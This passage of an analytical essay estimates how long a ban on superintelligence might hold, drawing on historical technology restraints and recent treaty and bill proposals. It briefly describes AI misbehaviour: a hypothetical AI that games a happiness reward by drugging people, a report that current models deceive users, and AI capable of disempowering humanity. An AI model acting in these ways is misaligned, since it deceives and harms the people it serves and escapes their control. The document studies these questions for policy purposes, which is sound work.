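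A permanent ban can therefore be imperfect, as long as its yearly failure rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep the total risk limited. Even a constant 0.05% a year, a twentieth of the initial 1%, reduces the chance of lasting ten thousand years to below 1%. A slow decline is also insufficient. If *h* falls from 1% at the start to 0.5% after ten years, 0.33% after twenty and 0.25% after thirty, and continues in the same pattern, the chance of survival still approaches zero, though extremely slowly.

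The starting failure rate matters less than whether the rate falls over time. A ban with an annual failure rate that starts at 5% and halves every decade has about a 49% chance of lasting for ever, while one whose rate stays at 1% has no chance. People on both sides of the debate over permanent prevention therefore need to explain why a ban would or would not become safer as it aged.

In his survey of earlier attempts to control technology, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. At present AI needs visible data centres, which favours a ban, but a great many people want it and no single authority controls it. If the necessary equipment shrank, that advantage would disappear and *h* would rise.

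### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Limits on compute are vulnerable to this problem because better methods need less compute. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴, a thousand times fewer. If algorithmic progress divides the requirement by *a* every year, the system comes under the limit after log 1,000 ÷ log *a* years.

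| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until a permitted run is enough | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 | High estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 6-fold | 4 | Illustration |
| 3-fold | 6 | Main estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 2.5-fold | 8 | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models |
| 1.5-fold | 17 | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
| 1.2-fold | 38 | Illustration of research slowed by a ban |

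If progress is threefold per year, a thousandfold margin lasts about six years. Lowering the limit tenfold adds only about two more years.

Researchers disagree about which row describes reality. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed many AI tests on a common scale and found somewhat faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies. An earlier estimate had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but when Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small experiments, these explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

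If future improvements also show their value only at large scale, a limit on training runs would slow the research that undermines it. But a limit of 10²⁴ operations might not slow that research much, because it would still allow experiments far bigger than the small ones in which Gundlach and colleagues found little progress.

Another reason for caution is that historical estimates mostly measure how few resources developers need to match existing systems. Matching a known result with fewer resources is easier than reaching a new one, because developers know that the result is possible and can often copy part of the method or learn from the earlier system's answers. If a ban took effect before anyone had built the dangerous system, developers would not have this help, so the resources required might fall more slowly than the table suggests.

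A legal limit counted in operations stays the same as chips get cheaper, but more groups can afford to break it. Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that the power of a chip doubles every couple of years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years, even without better algorithms. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a group that can afford a run of 10²⁴ operations today could afford the dangerous run in less than five years. Controls on chip production would therefore reduce the number of potential violators, although they would not stop algorithms from improving.

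### Progress depends on people

The rates in the table come from a period in which companies spent more on AI research every year. A ban would presumably end that growth and so change the rates. The measure *r* from the previous section, which compares gains in capability with cumulative research effort, makes it possible to estimate by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, all the research ever done amounts to about one and a half times the latest year's research, because 1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + … = 1.5. At their *r* of 1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency requires a thousand times as much cumulative research. This would take about 1,500 years if a ban froze effort at its present level, compared with a little over six years if effort continued to triple.

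That figure shows how much the possible length of a ban depends on the growth of research, but it is far too sensitive to its assumptions to serve as a forecast. Researchers would need only about 46 years if *r* is 2 and their effort stays constant, or about 52 if *r* is 1 and effort grows by 10% a year. The calculation also assumes that humans do the research. An automated workforce a thousand times as productive as today's researchers could do 1,500 years of work in eighteen months, so a ban that stopped large training runs but allowed automated research would lose most of this benefit.

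A long ban might even reverse progress, because people forget skills they do not use. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers and found that the work relied on *tacit knowledge*, judgement that people acquire by practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. They argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in the sense that, if governments stopped designing them and the experienced designers retired without training successors, a later government would have to reinvent part of the craft.

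The loss of expertise is one of the few mechanisms that would make a ban safer with age. Suppose the ban's annual failure rate depends on how many people have experience building the largest AI systems, and falls linearly from 1% to zero over forty years as they retire. The cumulative failure rate is then half of 1% × 40, or 0.2, so the ban has about an 82% chance (e^−0.2) of lasting forever.

A failure rate of zero is unrealistic, since people can relearn a skill, and it is easier to reinvent something when one knows it is possible. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it first appears. Training a very large model probably takes much practical judgement, but AI researchers have published many of their methods as papers and code. AI systems that help to build other AI systems also preserve this skill, so it would not be lost when researchers retire. Knowledge would fade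 only if the ban also removed or restricted existing systems, including any hidden copies.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts questioned more directly whether advanced AI is inevitable. She pointed out that people often slow down or abandon technologies that someone would have found valuable, so an economic incentive does not guarantee that a technology will be built. She also challenged the comparison of AI development to an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains power over the loser, but if an AI would probably kill its builders along with everyone else, being first brings no advantage and each competitor has an interest in refusing to build it.

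Her argument answers Vinge's claim that competition makes bans useless, provided the competitors believe in the danger. The argument is weaker if they disagree about the danger. Even if nineteen of twenty potential developers think the risk is intolerable, the ban fails if the twentieth thinks it is small and can act alone. Sandberg similarly observes that large groups always contain some outliers. Clear evidence of danger would bring the competitors' beliefs closer together and lower the ban's failure rate, but years without an accident might do the opposite.

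### Mistakes in using the estimate

A ban could delay an intelligence explosion for a long time even if it could not prevent one forever. A ban with a constant 1% chance of failing each year is practically certain to fail within a thousand years, but it lasts a hundred years on average and has an even chance of lasting sixty-nine. The fact that a ban cannot be permanent therefore does not settle whether the delay would be worth its downsides.

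The opposite mistake is to treat early success as evidence of permanence. A ban with a nearly 7% chance of failing each year has a 50% chance of surviving its first decade, and one with a 26% chance of failing each year still has a 5% chance. A ban would have to last about 30,000 years before we could conclude from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.01% a year.

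An estimate also has to include uncertainty about the failure rate itself. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be fragile, with a 5% chance of failing each year, or robust, with a 0.01% chance. Its chance of lasting a century is about 50%, because a robust ban would almost certainly survive that long and a fragile one would almost certainly fail. Using the average of the two rates, about 2.5% a year, would put the chance at only 8%. Estimates based on a single average rate are therefore too pessimistic over long periods.

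After this ban has held for ten years, the probability that it is the robust kind rises from 50% to only 63%. Most of the evidence has to come from other sources: whether the number of people able to break the ban is growing or shrinking, whether the equipment they need is getting cheaper, and how long comparable restraints on other technologies have held.

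## Checking the estimate against past technological restraint

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back weapons, medical procedures and whole lines of research. The record of these attempts is the best available check on any estimate of how long an AI ban might last. Supporters of a ban count it as a success that only a few countries have nuclear weapons, while sceptics think a few is already too many.

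### What counts as success

Most past restraints limited the use or spread of something that already existed. Such a restraint can succeed despite some violations, just as a speed limit saves lives even though some drivers ignore it. Permanently preventing an intelligence explosion is a much stricter requirement, because prevention fails the first time anyone starts one, even if ninety-nine of the hundred laboratories able to do so refuse.

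A long record of compliance also proves little if nobody was able or willing to break the ban. For example, no country has stationed nuclear weapons on the Moon since a treaty forbade it in 1967, but weapons there would have had little military use. The most informative cases are those where someone had both the means and a strong reason to go ahead.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons in 1945, before any international restraint existed, so later efforts could only limit their number and spread. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a brief period after the war when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The best-known proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union opposed it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

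Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went much better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the legal site Verfassungsblog, reports that governments had undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

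South Africa even gave up nuclear weapons it had already built. It dismantled all six around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. The weapons had become more of a burden than a protection because the Cold War was ending, foreign troops were leaving the region, and the government wanted to escape its international isolation.

Several things kept the number of nuclear powers low. Making the material for a bomb requires large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find. Allies such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection instead of building their own weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave its members access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections.

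Even so, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built their first weapons after 1970. That is four new nuclear powers in 56 years, or about 7% a year. Only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a weapon, which suggests that the treaty restrained its members better than it restrained other countries. This rate is a good result for a policy meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But if a ban on AI were violated at the same rate, and the first violation ended it, the ban would have less than a 3% chance of lasting fifty years.

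### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries that join it to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business.

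In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little firm evidence of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence only in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the programme as its best example of a government doing something widely condemned because it thought it could do so in secret.

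For about seventeen years, the convention therefore looked much more successful than it was. Such delays in detection affect any estimate of a failure rate. If inspectors typically needed seventeen years to uncover a secret AI project, twenty years without a detected violation would be good evidence only about the first three years.

Most other countries seem to have obeyed the convention, partly because they had little use for the weapons. Germs are hard to aim and may infect the army that releases them. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Some former Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. When nobody can check whether a treaty is being kept, a government may therefore break it because it suspects that others already have.

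Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials doubted that inspectors could distinguish weapons work from ordinary biology, and they worried about companies' trade secrets. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would likewise have to distinguish banned research from permitted work and address companies' concerns about trade secrets.

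### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

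It is hard to know how much laws against human cloning have done to prevent it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few parents would accept such odds when ordinary fertility treatment can give most of them a child. Human cloning may be rare, or may never have happened, mainly because almost nobody had a good reason to try it.

Heritable gene editing tested restraint more severely because it was technically much easier. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants may inherit. Researchers showed in 2012 that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls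 whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV.

The consensus had lasted less than three years. He needed only a small team and access to fertility treatment, with no reactor or missile site that others could detect. Several American scientists knew about his plans beforehand. None raised a public alarm, though Bill Joy had hoped that scientists would report colleagues who broke a ban.

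A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. By then a third edited child had been born, but no wave of imitators followed. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none that explicitly permitted them. The restraint has worked fairly well at keeping the practice rare, but it failed to prevent the first case because one capable person decided to ignore it.

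In 2026 national laws and professional norms still restrain heritable human genome editing, but no treaty binds every country. Commercial pressure on this restraint has grown. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing. That same year, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

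### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life is the closest match to an AI ban because it aims to stop something that does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things have two possible mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life almost always uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise it.

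Some laboratories had hoped to build a mirror cell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019 to design and build such cells. Few people had examined the danger closely. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when Wired asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he initially replied that they could not infect people.

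Church later changed his mind. In December 2024 he and 37 other scientists, several of whom had previously wanted to create mirror life, warned about it in the journal Science, alongside a 299-page technical report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria. It also reported that an independent review by Germany's biological safety committee had supported the main findings. Meetings in California and Paris won the support of hundreds more scientists, ethicists and officials.

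Governments and international bodies began to act on mirror life in 2026. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global forum on the subject in March, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium. In July the US government banned federal funding for a list of dangerous experiments. A footnote quoted in Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But there is still no binding global ban, and a privately funded laboratory would escape many of these restrictions.

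Scientists also disagree about how early in the research a ban should apply. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and can make useful medicines, so a ban on all mirror chemistry would forgo those benefits. A ban on the finished organism would apply too late. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand. A ban on superintelligence itself has the same difficulty.

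This restraint has lasted less than two years, and nobody could have broken it in that time. The scientists estimated in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts them ten to thirty years away. The restraint will be tested only once a laboratory can make one, which may happen sooner than expected. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell, though not a mirror one, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the remaining work.

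Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, names five conditions that made the restraint possible. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no country had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The article claims all five were necessary, which a single case cannot establish, but they are still a useful checklist. AI largely fails to meet them. Its researchers disagree about the danger, the field is large, and governments regard AI as a source of national power. Microsoft alone had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023. Some pioneers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned about AI's dangers, but companies have continued to develop it.

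### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering has far larger potential gains than mirror life. A country or group of countries would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country might gain about $10 billion a year. Several countries could afford it, but none has attempted it.

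Opponents stopped the technology at the research stage. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, called for research, and by 2009 more than fifty papers were appearing each year. Since 2010, scientists have planned two outdoor experiments on it, but opposition prevented both. In Heninger's account, large countries hesitate because opponents block the experiments needed to measure the risks well enough.

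This is encouraging for people who want to restrain AI, because a small number of scientists and campaigners held back something worth trillions of dollars. But they acted before the field had grown, and one respected scientist ended the taboo on research. The restraint on experiments may be weakening too. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes research that is starting to include small outdoor experiments, and Scientific American's *As Earth's Climate Unravels, More Scientists Are Ready to Test Geoengineering* reports growing support for them among climate scientists.

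Individual violations also matter less here. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without official permission, and the following year Mexico announced a ban on such experiments. A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. Anyone who wanted to cool the planet would have to keep spraying for years, and governments could see it and intervene.

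### How researchers chose their cases, and what they concluded

Geoengineering is one of three cases that AI Impacts has studied in detail. The others are nuclear power, which some countries have restricted at a cost that AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates at $1–10 billion a year, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then investigate the promising ones.

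A list of technologies that people resisted can show why restraint happens, but not how often. Suppose researchers found ten cases. The rate of restraint would be 50% if societies had faced twenty tempting technologies and 1% if they had faced a thousand, but the list would be the same. Estimating the rate would require a list of tempting technologies compiled without knowing which ones people had resisted.

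AI Impacts concluded that social norms can restrain valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists are particularly influential while a field is young. It also found that preventing people from using a technology slows its development, because engineers learn by building. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building nuclear power plants about tenfold, and the industry lost much of the experience that might have made plants cheaper. Regulators are this cautious partly because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

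The main weakness of these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is often unclear who was tempted to pursue the technology. Nuclear power would have reduced air pollution for everyone, but no company could charge for the cleaner air. A vaccine maker could not collect the full value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the benefits of AI more easily, so these examples probably make restraint on AI look easier than it would be.

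Maas's collection is much broader. In a comment on his project, he reported about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation. They include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled, and a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines that the US government ended in the early 1990s.

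The list is so broad that it is hard to use as evidence about bans. Some of the technologies arrived late only because nobody had thought of them. Maas mentions the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, although the electric cars' limited batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. An estimate of how long a ban on AI would last should exclude such cases.

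Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than a simple theory of national self-interest would predict, and that governments sometimes gave up workable technologies because of risks, treaties or public pressure. But he does not think AI would be easy to restrain. Governments and companies have found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all, and he recommends restraint as a backup strategy.

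### Where AI stands

The table compares the cases. For nuclear weapons, the years refer to the limit on their spread, since nobody prevented the first one.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Heritable gene editing | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or commercial value | Very high military value | Limited military value | Small but growing commercial value | Very little | High, but spread across the world | Very high, both military and commercial |
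| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars | Low for a crude weapon, high for a large arsenal | Low | High, with years of research | $1–10 billion a year | Probably billions of dollars, but falling |
| Visibility | High | Low | Low until a birth | Low | High at full scale | High for large data centres, low for algorithms |
| Capable actors | Dozens of countries | Most countries with a modern drug industry | Many laboratories and clinics | None yet | Large countries, perhaps some companies | A few companies and countries, probably more later |
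| Years held | 56, with four new nuclear powers | Almost none before a secret breach | Less than 3 | Less than 2, untested | About 50 since the first proposal | No ban yet |
| Does one breach end the ban? | No | No | No, but it ends prevention of the first case | Probably | No | Possibly |

Like nuclear weapons, AI is valuable and requires large facilities. Advanced chips come from dozens of highly sophisticated plants, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says this concentration is a large part of what makes monitoring feasible. But it adds that better algorithms could dramatically reduce the computing power developers need, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb cannot fall very far. Inspectors would also find AI harder to recognise.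 A reactor is easy to identify even when half-built, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

AI is closer to mirror life in the damage that one violation could do. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of installations, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system can endanger the whole world, a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would still be inadequate. The first breach might not always be fatal, since a government could still shut down a forbidden training run if it discovered the run early enough. Control would be much harder once a dangerous system existed. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) would then require inspectors to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running it.

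None of the other technologies combines as large a reward for breaking a ban with as little room for violations as AI does. Nuclear weapons offered a large reward, and ten countries, including South Africa, built them. Mirror life allows no mistakes, but its creator would gain almost nothing. Past successes and failures therefore cannot show whether a permanent ban on AI would work, because nobody has yet tried a ban under these conditions.

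### What the record implies about the failure rate

We can still make a rough estimate from the restraints that aimed to prevent a first case. The restraint on human cloning has lasted about 29 years without a confirmed breach. The consensus against heritable gene editing lasted three years before He Jiankui broke it, and the one against mirror life has lasted nearly two. Combined, that is one breach in about 34 years, or roughly 3% a year. At this rate, a ban would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting fifty years.

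Because there is only one breach to count, the 95% range for the yearly failure rate is wide, from below 0.1% to about 16%. A ban at the low end would probably last more than a century, while one at the high end would probably fail within five years. The 1% used in several earlier examples is well inside this range, but so are rates nearly ten times lower and ten times higher.

The estimate also depends too heavily on which cases we include to settle whether prevention can be permanent. Most of the 34 years come from human cloning, which tempted very few people, so the true rate for something as valuable as AI is probably higher than 3%. If we add the Biological Weapons Convention as a ban that failed in its first year, the estimate rises to nearly 6%. If we instead leave out cloning, there is one breach in five years, or 20%.

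The historical record also makes restraint look rarer than it was, and this bias is hard to correct. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that nobody built are mostly forgotten. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers gave it up for other reasons. Suppose governments considered sixty dangerous technologies, built twenty and abandoned forty. If historians knew about all twenty but only ten of the forty, they would find restraint in a third of cases, although the true share was two-thirds.

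Secrecy creates the opposite bias. Successful violators have good reasons to hide what they did, and the Soviet biological weapons programme might have stayed secret for longer if nobody had defected. Missing records can therefore make restraint look either weaker or stronger than it was, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Modern bans are also too recent to be evidence of permanence, and better records would not change that. Even if every country had obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention since 1972, 54 years without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5% a year. Maas lists one much older example, a ban on firearms by Japan's Tokugawa shoguns that lasted about 250 years, although historians dispute how complete it was. The shoguns ruled an isolated country where one government could control the gunsmiths. In the 1850s American warships forced Japan to open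 its ports, and within a few years its rulers were buying modern guns.

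## Testing the bans that have been proposed

In May 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to name one AI regulation that was detailed enough to enforce and that he believed would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky claimed that every supporter of regulation he had met had failed this challenge. It is a good test because it evaluates a rule by the results of trying to enforce it, including any failures.

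In 2025 and 2026, researchers, politicians and former technology executives made proposals including a draft treaty, a bill in the US Congress, a system of military threats and a public call for a prohibition. To meet the challenge, a proposal has to specify what it forbids, how others would detect a breach, what would happen to the violator and when the ban would end.

### Hibbard's answer

The exchange began when Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called for a government agency to monitor AI development. He thought that companies would design AI for profit and governments would design it for power, and that only a strong public movement could make them protect everyone else. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), had written two years before Hibbard's critique that he would expect any regulations Congress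 adopted to be "completely unworkable".

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the challenge with a draft rule. It would cover any machine that learns and can do at least N operations a second, and Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project could build these machines, with exemptions for harmless uses. In a looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams.

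To enforce the rule, Hibbard suggested chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. He also proposed paying informers and creating international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Enforcement would end once safe superintelligent systems existed, because they could deal with the problem themselves.

Yudkowsky attacked the goal in a reply that Hibbard quoted the next day. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could get its reward by drugging people or making vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent system would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work. Neither man could test his claim, but Yudkowsky's objection is more serious for a regulator, because inspectors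 would see nothing wrong until it was too late.

Most of Hibbard's ideas about enforcement reappear in the recent proposals, but his numbers are out of date. His limit, N, was 10¹⁵ operations a second, 25 times the speed of the largest computing site he mentioned. By 2025 a single Nvidia H100 chip, costing about $31,000, could do roughly that many of the low-precision operations used in AI training. Hibbard also considered restricting the open sale of chips faster than a thousandth of N, or 10¹² operations a second, which he thought would be plenty for graphics and sound. A PlayStation 5 is ten times as fast as that, so a government that had adopted this limit would by now have had to raise it or require licences for games consoles.

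### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed recent answer comes from Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues there published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, govern it through an executive council and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

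The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so neither company could legally train its model again. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous. People could still use existing AI, and developers could build specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars.

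Inspectors would look for breaches mainly by tracking chips. They would monitor every site with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 might run at half its peak speed during training, or 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 16 would then take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule on cluster size would therefore make the forbidden runs hard to hide, but not the smallest runs that need approval.

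Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Suppose the world has chips equivalent to ten million H100s, and intelligence agencies locate 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, and a run of 10²⁷, the size assumed for a dangerous system in an earlier example, in under eight months. They would use about 140 megawatts of electricity, which might reveal them unless their owners spread them over many sites and accepted slower training. Inspectors therefore need to estimate the number of missing chips as well as their share of the total, because a report that accounts for 99% of chips may sound reassuring even when the missing 1% is enough for a breach.

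Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because they expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical tools for checking compliance were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Verification would then depend less on new inventions than on whether each power would let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

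Research is harder to check than chips. The treaty restricts research because compute requirements would otherwise keep falling until the limits on compute became useless. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the operations needed about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such invention, and an approach to AI outside today's machine learning might need far less compute from the start.

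The treaty's remedy is to monitor the researchers who have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers could use only officially listed methods in approved training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Informers are more useful against large projects than small ones. If each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, and they decide independently, a project of fifty people has a 64% chance of exposure within a year. A project of ten has only an 18% chance. But even a very large project can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. In a police state people may be too frightened to report anything, so the number of possible informers is a poor guide to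 the chance of discovery.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could take stronger measures to disrupt its project. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on somebody being willing to use or threaten force. Enforcement would also have to be fast. Because existing chips would remain in use, a country that openly abandoned the agreement might train a dangerous system before others could react. Scher and colleagues point out that the country might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and factories if governments dismantled them, but they chose the riskier version to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

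Scher and colleagues propose a long delay followed by a more careful attempt at superintelligence, which they describe as something people will "eventually" develop. The agreement would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a several-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Another is a single, globally monitored project that would proceed with caution.

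Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it when it appeared in 2025, but that advances in AI could weaken it. One such advance is AI that can automate much of AI research. Once it exists, limiting new training is no longer enough, and inspectors also have to control how people use existing systems, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. A year after the agreement appeared, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. This does not show that the agreement would now fail, but anyone who relies on the 2025 judgement should first check whether existing models could do the research that the agreement forbids.

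The performance of the best model trained legally each year would be a useful warning sign. If a new model trained with just under 10²⁴ operations outperformed the best models from before the treaty, the compute limit would no longer be limiting capability.

### A ban in American law

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September. Its temporary pause on advanced AI applies above a measurable threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. This is ten times the limit in the draft treaty, so companies could still train models the size of R1.

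The target of the permanent ban is much less clear, and published descriptions of it differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before they introduced the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that people could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In The Standard's account of the House bill, the ban covers AI that *surpasses* human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that is able to destroy or disempower humanity.

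The difference between matching and surpassing people matters because a system that only matched expert researchers could still automate their work and start the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. Such a system would be illegal under the summary's wording, but under the later wording it might remain legal until it had produced something more capable.

The bill partly covers this gap by banning AI that shows "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls them. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Inspectors can test for these abilities before superintelligence exists, but the list may be too broad. Scher and colleagues report that existing models lie to their users, so a strict reading of the rule on deception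 might outlaw products on sale today, while a loose reading would leave regulators to decide how much deception to allow.

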